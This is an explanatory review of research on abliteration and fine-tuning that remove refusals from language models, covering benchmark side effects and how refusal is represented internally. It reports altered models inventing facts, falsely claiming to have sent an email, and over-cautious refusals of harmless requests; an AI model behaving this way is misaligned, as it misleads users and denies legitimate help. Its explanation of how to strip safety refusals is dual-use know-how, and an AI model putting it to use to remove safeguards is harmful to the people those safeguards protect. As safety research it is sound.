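In Fafuła's study, the edited Gemma model came with an outdated template. It wrapped the instructions in the brackets and labels of a programming list and replaced each line break with the characters `\n`. The model still gave plausible answers, so the fault was not visible in the output.

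Fafuła found it by comparing hashes of the original and edited models' files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. Because a different file is not always a fault, he also used the token counts logged during the experiment to check whether both templates turned the same conversation into the same tokens. The edited Qwen model also came with a different template, but it produced identical prompts, and the token counts matched in all 1,080 combinations of company and week. In the repeat run for Gemma, he changed only the template.

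Compression can also produce false findings about an edit. Many people run models in a quantised form, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. In an early pilot, Fafuła compared an original and an edited model that had gone through different quantisation programs, and the edited model's low-confidence answers had disappeared. When he repeated the comparison with unquantised files, low-confidence answers became more common in edited Gemma. The pilot models' five answers to the same question disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the unquantised files. He attributes this difference largely to compression noise and a complicated prompt.

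Even careful researchers can introduce differences when they save an edited model. Young's edited versions of Qwen3.5 4B lacked 15 blocks of numbers from the original file and stored 48 others less precisely. He notes that this alone changed the model's token probabilities. For some other models, he had to recalculate the edit when saving the final file. Doing so on a different type of graphics card changed the number of refusals on 100 test prompts by 5 to 9, compared with at most 2 on the original card.

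The best way to isolate the effect of an edit is to use the same template for both models and either leave both unquantised or quantise both with the same program. Li and colleagues used the same software and settings for both versions of Gemma, but both were quantised, and the edited one was a ready-made file from a community publisher. The extra unusable answers in Python, C and C++ could therefore come from the edit, the quantisation or the conversion of the file.

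## Does it lose knowledge, mathematical skill or truthfulness?

Studies of edited models rely heavily on three benchmarks that developers also use to compare new models. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. GSM8K has school mathematics word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. TruthfulQA has questions to which the popular answer is false, such as whether a juice fast clears toxins from the body. MMLU and GSM8K scores usually change little after direct edits, though GSM8K scores have occasionally collapsed. TruthfulQA scores often fall by several points.

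### Three edits of the same model

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, made three different edits to each of three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. He tested every version with its weights compressed in the same way. The table lists the scores of each model's three edited versions from lowest to highest.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, three edited versions | Largest fall on MMLU |
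|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58% | 40.11%, 43.59%, 44.35% | 0.49 points |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52% | 47.61%, 48.29%, 48.37% | 0.76 points |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.89% | 52.08%, 70.51%, 72.40% | 1.56 points |

Changes in mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81. Both extremes came from the same original model, Yi, edited in two different ways, so differences between original models can't explain this range.

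The gain is probably noise. Each Yi score has a standard error of about 1.2 to 1.4 points, which reflects the limited number of questions. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a difference between two scores is

√(1.25² + 1.23²) ≈ 1.75 points

so a gain of 1.51 is smaller than one standard error. The loss of 18.81 is about ten times its standard error. Independence is only a rough assumption, because both versions answered the same questions, but no reasonable correction would make the loss disappear.

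The nine edited models lost an average of 2.7 points on GSM8K. One version of Yi accounts for about three-quarters of the total loss, and without it the average loss is 0.7 points. The other two edited versions of Yi showed no apparent harm, so testing a single version is not enough to establish how abliteration affects mathematical skill in Yi, let alone in other models.

Young also made each edit only once, so the bad result could come from the method or from an unlucky run. In his 2026 study, Young repeated the same edit with different random starting points, and the share of harmful requests that the model refused varied with a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Two separately edited models therefore had to differ by about 26 points before he could rule out ordinary variation between runs. Those figures are for refusals, and mathematical skill may vary less.

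### How small faults become wrong answers

Young concluded that mathematics is the ability most sensitive to abliteration. One reason he gives is that a word problem takes several steps, and an early mistake makes the later steps wrong too. Small error rates therefore add up, as they do over the tokens of a program. If each problem took five independent steps, a drop in accuracy per step from about 93% to 88% would be enough to produce Yi's fall from 71% to 52%. Errors have less room to build up in a multiple-choice question.

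This can explain only part of the difference. The edit lowered Yi's mathematics score by 18.81 points but its MMLU score by only 1.56, well below the drop of five or six points per step in the example. Either the edit damaged arithmetic more than recall in this model, or something other than faulty reasoning lowered the mathematics score.

Young suggests that refusal and mathematics may share some of the model's internal mechanisms. The other two edits of Yi cast doubt on this, since both were meant to remove refusals and neither measurably harmed its mathematics. However, they might have removed fewer refusals. Young reports the remaining refusals for only one of the three kinds of edit, so the results cannot show whether he is right. Mathematics is also not always the first ability to suffer. In the control experiment of his later study, Gemma 4 lost 53 points on a programming test while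 its score on school mathematics hardly changed.

A mathematics score can also fall because the model never finishes its answer. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a practitioner's comparison of edited versions of one Google model, gives an example. *Gemma 4 12B Unified* reports that one version got stuck in a loop of reasoning on 19.6% of the GSM8K problems and scored 71.4% overall. If every loop counted as a wrong answer, the model was right on about 89% of the problems it did answer:

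0.714 ÷ (1 − 0.196) ≈ 0.89

That was 0.2 points better than the original on the same measure. The answered problems may have been the easier ones, so this doesn't prove that the model's arithmetic was intact. For the user, a model that never reaches an answer is no better than one that gets it wrong, but these are different faults, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish them. Young's marking was strict about the form of the answer, so Yi may also have lost some points for correct results in the wrong form. Reading the failed solutions would show how many.

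### What TruthfulQA measures

The drop on TruthfulQA is smaller than Yi's loss in mathematics but much more consistent across models. Arditi and colleagues found a drop in every model they tested, including 1.4 points in Qwen 72B and 3.5 in Yi 34B. Kabir and Tiganj found that abliteration lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score from 62.9% to 60.2% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 55.0% to 50.8%. The model in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* lost 7.1 points, although its scores on MMLU, everyday reasoning and instruction following changed by at most one point.

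What these percentages mean depends on the scoring. In the usual versions the model writes nothing. Software gives it a question with a list of possible answers and calculates how probable the model considers each one. One version, MC1, counts the question as correct if the single true answer has the highest probability. The other, MC2, allows several true answers and gives partial credit:

MC2 = (total probability of the true answers) ÷ (total probability of all listed answers)

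An MC2 score can therefore fall even if the model's favourite answer never changes, because its preference for the truth has become weaker.

Researchers and practitioners have offered several explanations for the fall. Many of the questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation. Models learn to answer cautiously on these subjects, and an edit aimed at refusal may weaken that caution too. The edited model may also have become more likely to accept whatever a question assumes. The score itself may be misleading, because a model can score well or badly on multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to truth. Finally, the edit may have erased some knowledge, although the stable MMLU scores are evidence against this.

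### Was careless editing to blame?

A series of 2026 posts on the discussion forum LessWrong examined this question in one model. The author gives no full name but publishes the code on GitHub as chris544460. The first post compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B with an abliterated version from huihui-ai, the publisher whose models Fafuła used. People had downloaded that version about 216,000 times.

The edited model scored 83.78% on MMLU, against 84.44% for the original. It lost 1.42 points in the humanities and gained 0.48 in a group of miscellaneous subjects. It lost much more on TruthfulQA: 5.75 points on MC1 and 6.87 on MC2. The comparison made a general loss of knowledge unlikely, but it covered only one edited model, which its publisher described as the product of a crude proof of concept, so the losses might have come from poor workmanship.

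In the second post, *I Bet Abliteration's Cost Was Sloppy Implementation. I Was Wrong* (2026), the author predicted that careless editing would explain about 75% of the loss. To test this, they made their own edit of the same original model and checked that it left responses to harmless prompts largely unchanged. They then tested all three versions in one session with the same software.

| Version of Qwen3.5 27B | MC1 | MC2 |
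|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.27% | 58.36% |
| Publisher's edit | 34.52% | 51.34% |
| Author's more careful edit | 35.25% | 52.20% |

The careful edit recovered only 0.86 of the 7.02 points lost on MC2, or about 12%. According to a check on 39 prompts, this recovery did not come from leaving more refusals in place. The author accepted that the result was almost exactly the opposite of the prediction and attributed the other 88% of the loss to abliteration itself.

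The experiment rules out this publisher's shortcuts as the cause of most of the loss. The division into 12% and 88% is less certain, because TruthfulQA has 817 questions and the gap between the two edits on MC1 is only about six questions, which could be chance. "Abliteration itself" is also a broad phrase for two edits that both removed a single direction, found in a similar way, from one model. A different kind of edit might cause a smaller loss. It is also unclear why the loss was more than four times what Arditi and colleagues had measured in the older and larger Qwen 72B.

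### Lost knowledge or changed answers?

A model can get a question wrong because it has lost the relevant fact, or because it still represents the fact but answers differently. In a third post, the author tried to tell these cases apart with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a model's activations, in this case whether a statement is true. The probe should become less accurate if an edit has erased knowledge, but not if the edit has changed only what the model does with that knowledge.

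The author first replaced TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scoring, because Turner and Kurzeja had shown that someone using simple tricks could get about two-thirds of the questions right without reading them. For example, one list of options includes two about falling into a lake, one about drowning in it, and one saying that nothing happens. The last is correct, and it is a good guess because the other three overlap. The author therefore used a version with two options per question, the best true answer and the best false one. On 790 usable questions, the original Qwen preferred the true answer 49.9% of the time and the edited version 46.3%. Both figures are close to chance because the test's designers chose questions that invite the wrong answer.

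After the same edit, the probe's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.7%, a change small enough to be chance. The activations still contained the information needed to separate truth from falsehood, although the model's answers had moved towards the falsehoods. The usual check on output probabilities had not detected this shift.

False answers in TruthfulQA are often catchier than true ones, so an edited model might have come to prefer familiar phrases rather than falsehoods. To test this, the author calculated a margin for each question:

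m = (average log-probability per token of the true answer) − (average log-probability per token of the false answer)

The margin is positive when the model prefers the truth. In Qwen, it fell by 0.113 on average, and by an estimated 0.120 after a statistical adjustment for the answers' length, word frequency and fluency. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 0.082 before the adjustment and 0.083 after it. Catchy phrasing therefore does not seem to explain the fall in either model.

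People don't ordinarily give a model two answers to choose from, so the author had three of the models answer the questions in their own words, after writing down predictions. One language model checked each answer for false claims without being told which version had written it. An answer counted as false only if a stronger language model agreed.

| Model | Preferred the true answer, original → edited | Made a false claim in its own words, original → edited |
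|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 49.9% → 46.3% | 18.6% → 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% → 42.4% | 42.2% → 47.7% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 45.6% → 44.6% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.3% → 51.7% | 31.5% → 30.8% |

The effect on Qwen was more than three times as large when it wrote freely. Its answers changed from truthful to false on 115 questions and from false to truthful on only 20. Llama changed about half as much. The fall in its score on the two-option test was clear under three of four scoring methods, but not under the one in the table. Changes in how often Yi and Gemma preferred the true answer were within the range expected by chance, and Gemma's free answers contained no more false claims than before. Gemma's average margin fell by only 0.013 after the adjustment for phrasing. The author had named Gemma beforehand as the model that should not change, which makes the pattern less likely to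 be due to chance.

More randomness in the edited models' writing is not a good explanation either. The models answered with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, and editing changed the spread of their predictions by at most a few percent.

These results come from one person who made one careful edit of each model. The four models differ in family, size and training, so the study can't show why two of them lost truthfulness and two did not. The marking models belonged to the same family and could make the same mistakes. Their agreement with human markers was 0.61 on a scale that corrects for chance, so the exact rates are uncertain. A successful probe shows that information about truth is present in the model, but not that the model used it to answer. LessWrong's automatic screening rejected the third post under a rule against text written or edited by language models, which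 isn't evidence about whether the measurements are right. The author published the code for the earlier experiments, but no independent group appears to have repeated the work, so the probe result is a promising lead that still needs confirmation.

### Which explanation fits best?

Misleading scores can't explain the whole fall, at least in Qwen, where it remained in a new format and was larger when the model wrote its own answers. They may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Wollschläger and colleagues measured a loss of 8.3 points in a Gemma model on the older multiple-choice test, while the LessWrong author found no clear loss with two answer options. The studies differed in their edits as well as their scoring, so finding the reason would require running both tests on the same edited models.

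The idea that TruthfulQA questions are close to those models refuse fits the contrast with MMLU, and it would explain why checking an edit on harmless prompts did so little to prevent losses on TruthfulQA. It does not explain why Yi and Gemma largely avoided those losses. The author suggests that the internal signals for refusal and truth may overlap in some models and not in others, but did not measure the overlap. A simpler first test would be to compare the losses on questions about conspiracies and stereotypes with those on questions about topics such as chewing gum.

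Editing could plausibly make a model more agreeable, because Siu and colleagues found more flattery when they suppressed refusal. The author's test for this was inconclusive because the original model already had the maximum score. One of the free-form answers shows why the explanations are hard to separate. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", original Qwen replied that the tune has no recorded composer, while edited Qwen confidently named one. The edited model may have been going along with the question's assumption that somebody composed the tune, or it may have become less likely to give an answer that resembles declining to answer.

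The second possibility deserves more attention than it has had. Many correct answers in TruthfulQA are denials, such as "nothing happens", "there is no scientific evidence" or "nobody knows". A model that is less willing to disappoint the user with such answers would do worse on TruthfulQA while keeping its knowledge of chemistry or history. This would fit Qwen's increase in false claims, much of which came from invented details like those in the "Twinkle" answer, and the loss of words expressing doubt in Fafuła's experiment. If the explanation is right, edited models should do worst where the true answer is a denial and lose little where it is a positive fact. Researchers could check this with the questions they already have.

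## Does retraining change ordinary behaviour more than a direct edit?

Retraining is less targeted than a direct edit, so it might well disturb more of a model's ordinary behaviour. Two studies compare retraining with direct edits on the same original models. In both, retraining by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, usually did far more damage than a direct edit. Only one study covers reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behaviour in the model's own answers, and its results vary with the model and the test.

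### Three altered versions of two models

Kabir and Tiganj gave altered models personality questionnaires and tested their skills, truthfulness and social judgement. They made three altered versions each of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, one by direct edit, one by reinforcement learning and one by supervised fine-tuning. Both kinds of training used the same 64 harmful requests. All the altered versions complied with nearly all harmful requests on the main tests, so remaining refusal alone does not explain differences in their other behaviour.

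The scores in the table are percentages. GSM8K, HumanEval and TruthfulQA are the tests of mathematics, programming and common misconceptions described earlier. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of an answer. ToxiGen tests whether it recognises hateful statements about minority groups, and BBQ tests whether it avoids relying on social stereotypes.

| Model | Version | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | BBQ |
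|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 | 62.9 | 83.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen | Direct edit | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 60.2 | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 | 60.0 | 82.9 | 75.9 |
| Qwen | Supervised fine-tuning | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 44.7 |
| Llama | Original | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 55.0 | 84.9 | 64.1 |
| Llama | Direct edit | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 83.0 | 62.1 |
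| Llama | Reinforcement learning | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 | 45.0 | 76.0 | 49.1 |
| Llama | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the lowest score in every column for both models. Llama lost almost all its measured ability in mathematics and programming. Its score of zero on HumanEval suggests it had stopped writing programs in a usable form. The direct edits changed scores in mathematics, programming and instruction-following by less than two points.

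In both versions of the paper, fine-tuning hurt Qwen's GSM8K and HumanEval scores more than the direct edit did, but the size of the losses differs widely. In one version, fine-tuning cut the GSM8K score from 71.3% to 9.1% and the HumanEval score from 85.4% to 34.8%, while the direct edit left them at 69.4% and 84.8%. The other version, which the table follows, reports much smaller losses from fine-tuning. Differences in scoring explain part of the GSM8K gap, because the original model's score also differs between versions. They probably don't explain the HumanEval gap, because the original model scored 85.4% in both. The two versions probably describe separately trained models, in which case the damage from fine-tuning varied greatly between training runs.

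### Where the order changes

Edited Qwen lost 15 points on ToxiGen, while the version made by reinforcement learning lost half a point. Edited Qwen may be unable to recognise hatred, or it may have acquired a habit of answering "no", like the abliterated Qwen-2.5 in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* Edited Qwen's score on stereotypes rose slightly, which also counts against a general decline in social judgement.

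Reinforcement learning had larger side effects on Llama than the direct edit did. It lowered Llama's scores by 10 points on TruthfulQA, 8.9 on ToxiGen and 15 on BBQ, compared with 4.2, 1.9 and 2 for the direct edit. On a test of whether a described person shows a given virtue or vice, Llama's score fell from 87.0% to 70.2% after reinforcement learning and hardly changed after the edit. Llama's mathematics and programming scores rose slightly after reinforcement learning, so testing only those skills would have missed the declines.

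Another test measured how often the models accepted the premise and made up information when asked about things that do not exist. The original Qwen did so 60.8% of the time and the original Llama 16.0%. Reinforcement learning raised these rates to 98.8% and 97.0%, about as high as supervised fine-tuning did. The direct edit raised Qwen's rate to 75.5% but lowered Llama's to 12.5%.

Kabir and Tiganj saw a similar failure when they gave versions of Qwen a task that required sending an email, which none of them could do. The original replied that it could not send email. The edited and fine-tuned versions replied that they had sent the email, and the version trained with reinforcement learning wrote the message without mentioning that it was unable to send email.

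One likely reason is that training which rewards compliance gives a model no credit for admitting that it cannot help. When Kabir and Tiganj briefly trained the reinforcement-learning versions further, rewarding them for admitting their limits, the rate of made-up information fell to 78.8% for Qwen and 2.0% for Llama. The models did not start refusing harmful requests again. So this side effect came at least partly from what the original training rewarded.

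### Why reinforcement learning often preserves skills

Earlier research unrelated to refusals found that reinforcement learning tends to preserve a model's other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (2025) attributes this to how far the model moves from its original predictions, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they become more different.

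In one of its experiments, a model had to label images of handwritten digits, giving each even digit any even number and each odd digit any odd number. Labelling a 4 as "8" was therefore correct, and many different sets of labels would earn full marks, some of them closer to the model's original predictions than others. The model forgot more of its earlier abilities when training moved its predictions on the new task further from the original ones, and this relationship was the same for both kinds of training. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because it tended to find a solution close to the original predictions.

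Learning from its own answers may keep a model close to its original behaviour. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning also caused less forgetting when the training examples were answers a model had produced during reinforcement learning.

Distance is an imperfect predictor in language models, though. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between KL divergence and the loss on other tasks was 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the same two models as Kabir and Tiganj. Greater distance came with more forgetting with one set of training material, but with another it often came with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each of these correlations rests on only six data points.

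This research fits the mathematics and programming scores, which reinforcement learning changed little. It does not explain Llama's losses on stereotypes and virtue, which may not be forgetting. A model that learns to go along with harmful requests may do the same with questions about hatred and prejudice, which resemble the training material much more than algebra does.

### Putting the refusal direction back

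Kabir and Tiganj also tried to repair the altered models by restoring the original refusal direction while the models were running. The activations at one point in a model, h, split into two parts:

h = h⊥ + αv

Here v is the refusal direction, α is its strength on the current prompt, and h⊥ is everything else. The repair changes only the strength:

h′ = h + λ(α₀ − α)v

where α₀ is the strength in the original model on the same prompt. With λ = 1, the altered model gets exactly the original's value. With λ = 0, nothing changes. Suppose the strength is 6 in the original model and 1 in the altered one. A full repair adds 5 along the refusal direction and leaves all the other activity as it was.

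Restoring the direction brought back much of the refusal in the directly edited models and some of it in the models made by reinforcement learning, but had essentially no effect on those made by supervised fine-tuning. This order was the same in both model families.

The repair was almost guaranteed to work on the directly edited models, because it put back the component that the edit had removed. Its success does confirm that the mechanism that turns this signal into a refusal had survived. The repair's failure on the models with supervised fine-tuning is more informative, because it implies that the cause of their lost refusals must lie at least partly in other signals or in how later parts of the model respond to this one.

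The models trained with reinforcement learning fall in between. They kept much more of the original refusal signal than the fine-tuned ones but still complied. They also responded unusually well to an instruction to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering it. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the training left most of the internal signal in place but changed how it drives behaviour.

A broader comparison of activations supports this. The researchers measured how differently each model represented pairs of harmful requests and checked whether the pattern of differences matched the original model's. The pattern can match even if individual activations have changed, as long as requests that were similar before are still similar. By this measure and a related one, the models trained with reinforcement learning stayed closest to the originals, and the fine-tuned ones moved furthest.

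Kabir and Tiganj therefore describe the changes inside the model as localised for direct edits and distributed for supervised fine-tuning. A localised change can still have wide effects on behaviour, as edited Qwen's ToxiGen score shows. The repair test also measured only whether refusals returned, using the layer and strength that worked best, and not whether restoring the direction would undo the losses in truthfulness or the recognition of hateful statements. Testing this would be valuable, because a positive result would tie those side effects directly to the refusal signal.

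### Does a second study agree?

In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) compared direct edits with supervised fine-tuning in six models of 4 to 14 billion weights. Three were ordinary chat models, and three were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Neither method consistently removed more refusals.

Each cell below gives the result for the direct edit first and for fine-tuning second. The first column of results shows the average percentage loss on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The second shows the rise in the error rate on TruthfulQA, in percentage points. The third shows the rise, also in percentage points, in the share of meeting summaries that GPT-4o judged to contradict or go beyond the transcript.

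| Model | General loss | TruthfulQA errors | Unfaithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.6 / 11.8 | 0.9 / 13.2 | 1.3 / 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 / 20.0 | 2.8 / 10.2 | −11.4 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.3 / 16.4 | 3.5 / 9.2 | 0.0 / 47.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 5.4 / 2.8 | 2.8 / 7.8 | −1.4 / 30.6 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 1.1 / 14.3 | 6.2 / 6.9 | −2.6 / 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning | 5.5 / 14.9 | 5.4 / 6.3 | 4.0 / 28.0 |

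The studies mostly agree. Both include Llama 3.1 8B, and in both the direct edit slightly raised the model's IFEval score, while fine-tuning cut it by more than half. Direct edits also worsened TruthfulQA results in all six of Halloran's models and both of Kabir and Tiganj's. However, direct edits did not consistently make summaries less faithful. The edited models may therefore be more likely to repeat common misconceptions without being more likely to misreport a document they are given.

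Fine-tuning caused a larger general loss than the direct edit in every model except the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B, although Halloran writes that it did so in all of them. That model lost 5.4% from the edit and 2.8% from fine-tuning. The edit reduced its refusals of harmful requests only from 81.2% to 70.6%, so a small change in refusals does not guarantee small side effects. On TruthfulQA, direct edits lowered the other two reasoning models' scores almost as much as fine-tuning did.

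The reasoning models lost an average of 4.0% from direct edits, and the chat models lost 0.3%. Three models in each group are too few to establish a general rule, but the difference is a reason to test reasoning models separately. Other results on knowledge show smaller effects. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) removed the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion weights and measured changes of at most 2.1 points on 1,000 MMLU questions. In five of the six, the change was less than one point, about the same as from removing a random direction.

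### The method or the training examples?

Some of the damage from supervised fine-tuning probably comes from the examples rather than from the loss of refusals. Nearly all of Halloran's 5,000 training examples were book passages for the model to continue. Training mostly on such passages could easily make a model worse at following instructions, even without any harmful examples. Halloran did not train a model on the book passages alone to measure how much of the damage they caused.

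Fine-tuning the directly edited models on a large set of ordinary instructions and answers did not make them much less helpful or much more prone to hallucination, so fine-tuning does not have to be destructive. Some of their refusals also came back, so someone who adapts an edited model to a harmless task may find it refusing again.

Fine-tuning can damage a model even when it isn't meant to remove refusals. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), standard fine-tuning reduced the performance of a model with 7 billion weights to about that of a model with 1.5 billion. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions nearly eliminated this drop.

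The training setup also affects how much retraining changes a model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) could keep losses on a harder version of MMLU within 10% across 21 models, but Qwen3 8B's score fell from 59% to 18% when they set no such limit.

Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge this problem in their comparison. Their two training methods differed in the size and number of adjustments they made to the weights, and it was hard to choose a fair point to stop fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still refused more than the one made by reinforcement learning if they stopped early, but its other abilities deteriorated further if they continued. They also trained each version only once, on 64 examples, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. Their models had 7 and 8 billion weights and Halloran's largest had 14 billion, so it is unclear whether much larger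 models would show the same differences.

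## Why does removing refusals disturb other behaviour?

A direct edit usually does less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but it still changes how models answer TruthfulQA questions and bet on shares, which have no obvious connection with refusal. The best way to test a proposed cause is to change it and see whether the side effect changes too. Experiments of this kind give some support to two explanations, that the refusal direction also carries other information and that the edit shifts the model's activations on harmless prompts away from their normal values. Altered signal strength and compensation by later layers are also plausible, but nobody appears to have shown that they cause drift.

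### What the edit does to a harmless prompt

A model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer reads the current activations, a list of often thousands of numbers, and adds its own results to them. Let h be this list and r the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1. The product r·h, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, measures how strongly h points along r. Removing the direction gives

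h′ = h − (r·h)r

The strength along r is now zero for every prompt, and everything at right angles to r is unchanged. Editing the weights is meant to have the same effect by stopping the layers from writing anything along r.

Researchers usually find the refusal direction, r, by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Suppose harmless prompts average 2 along r and harmful prompts average 6. The difference is 4, but it would also be 4 if the averages were 0 and 4, so the subtraction doesn't show which value means "no refusal". The edit sets both groups to 0, a value neither normally had, which moves harmful prompts by 6 and harmless ones by 2. Later layers were trained with harmless prompts at around 2, but now receive them at 0.

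Harmless prompts also vary around their average. One might have a strength of 1 and another a strength of 3 because it sounds slightly risky. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about cutting off a fish's head, which an over-cautious model warns against because it "can be harmful to the fish's health". The edit reduces both strengths to 0. If later layers used that difference to set how much the model hedges, the model would lose some of its ordinary caution, even on requests it would never have refused.

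### A direction that carries more than refusal

Harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic, wording and apparent danger, as well as in whether the model refuses them. A direction calculated from the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets can include some of each difference, so removing it to reduce refusals can also remove some of what the model represents about topic, wording and danger.

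Wollschläger and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of direction matters. They searched for directions that would control refusal while leaving answers to harmless prompts unchanged, and compared them with ordinary difference-in-averages directions in seven models. Removing either kind suppressed refusals about equally, but removing the searched-for directions reduced TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average. The benefit varied widely, with the loss shrinking from 7.5 points to 2.9 in Qwen2.5 14B but only from 3.0 to 2.7 in Qwen2.5 3B. Part of the usual loss therefore comes from the particular direction removed rather than from the loss of refusal itself. The experiment does not identify what else the ordinary direction represents. The remaining loss could mean that refusal and truthfulness depend on some of the same mechanisms, or that the search was imperfect.

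In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Cristofano (2026) reports that the ordinary refusal direction overlaps with signals for logic, coding, writing style and uncertainty about facts, and that models drift less when an edit leaves the overlapping part alone. The paper is a single-author preprint, and it measures drift from the models' token predictions rather than their answers. In the model he analysed most closely, the concepts he tested accounted for only about 3.5% of the variation in the direction, and it isn't obvious how such a small share could cause most of the drift.

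One way to keep unwanted topics out of the edit is to compare harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) tried this and got directions that contained less information about topic but no longer affected refusal. The model may rely on topic to decide what to refuse, so the two cannot be fully separated. Or harmless prompts on alarming topics may also produce some of the refusal signal, which the subtraction then cancels out. The experiment used only one model architecture and does not establish which explanation, if either, is correct.

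*ALTSTEER* (2026) instead compares harmful prompts that a model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. Since both groups are harmful, the difference between them should reflect harm less and refusal more. However, the comparison was designed to steer how models refuse, and it does not show that a direction found this way would cause less drift.

Arditi and colleagues had left open whether the refusal direction represents danger. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined this in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and found that a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. The study read each model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the full prompt, after the markers that the conversation template adds. The activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful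 at the first point and by whether the model refused it at the second. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused resembled other harmless requests at the first point and refused requests at the second.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated a direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and added each separately to the activations for harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction added, and up to 100% with the refusal direction. To tell the two effects apart, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as though the model now judged the harmless request to be dangerous. The answer generally stayed at "No" when they added the refusal direction instead.

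This counts against the idea that the refusal direction is mainly a danger signal. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means that they are the same and 0 that they are at right angles. Removing one would leave almost all of the other:

√(1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

or 99.5% of its length. The harmfulness signal also hardly changed when the researchers fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests.

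The question about harm is an imperfect test of the model's judgement, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction could produce it whatever the model judged. When the researchers weakened the refusal direction instead, the model tended to answer "Certainly" even when the request was harmless. A general push towards "yes" could make an edited model accept a user's false assumption, or choose the hopeful answer in a task like Fafuła's. But it can't fully explain the changed judgements, because the abliterated Qwen-2.5 in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* leaned towards "no" when asked whether something was wrong.

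### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues called their direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. If so, drift depends on what else that direction affects and how the edit removes it. If refusal instead has several directions, an edit could leave some refusals in place, and a broader edit that removed those too might disturb more of the model.

Wollschläger and colleagues found regions of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They call these regions cones because any mixture of a few basic directions stays inside the region as long as none of the amounts is negative. Larger Qwen models seemed to have room for more dimensions. The team also found independent directions that hardly affected one another's strength. Removing several of these together suppressed more refusals than removing one, which suggests that they act on partly different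 mechanisms.

A search through thousands of dimensions may find directions that can control refusal but that the model seldom uses. Wollschläger and colleagues addressed this by showing that specially constructed text could weaken one of the independent directions, which means that this direction does respond to the prompt. However, they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, and they acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

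Joad and colleagues calculated 11 directions, each from a different kind of request, such as hateful or incomplete ones. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. Yet adding any one of them made the model refuse 92–100% of harmful requests and 93–100% of harmless ones. The refusals differed more in wording than in frequency. Some directions produced moral judgements, and others short expressions of confusion or reminders that the model was not human.

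These figures come from changes strong enough to make the model refuse almost everything, so the directions' effects could not differ much. Removing the directions revealed larger differences. In Qwen 7B, removing one direction undid about 1% of the refusals of harmful prompts, and removing another undid 74%. A direction calculated from all 11 kinds of request had a broad effect in all three models tested, which suggests that different refusals have a part in common.

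Joad and colleagues looked for that common part using sparse autoencoders, programs that break activations into simpler features. A small group of features recurred across many kinds of refusal, while a larger group appeared in only one or a few. This helps reconcile the two accounts. Many different directions can push a model into refusing if they all strengthen the shared features, but removing a direction prevents a refusal only if that refusal depended on it. The fact that directions have similar effects when added is therefore weak evidence that removing them would have the same side effects.

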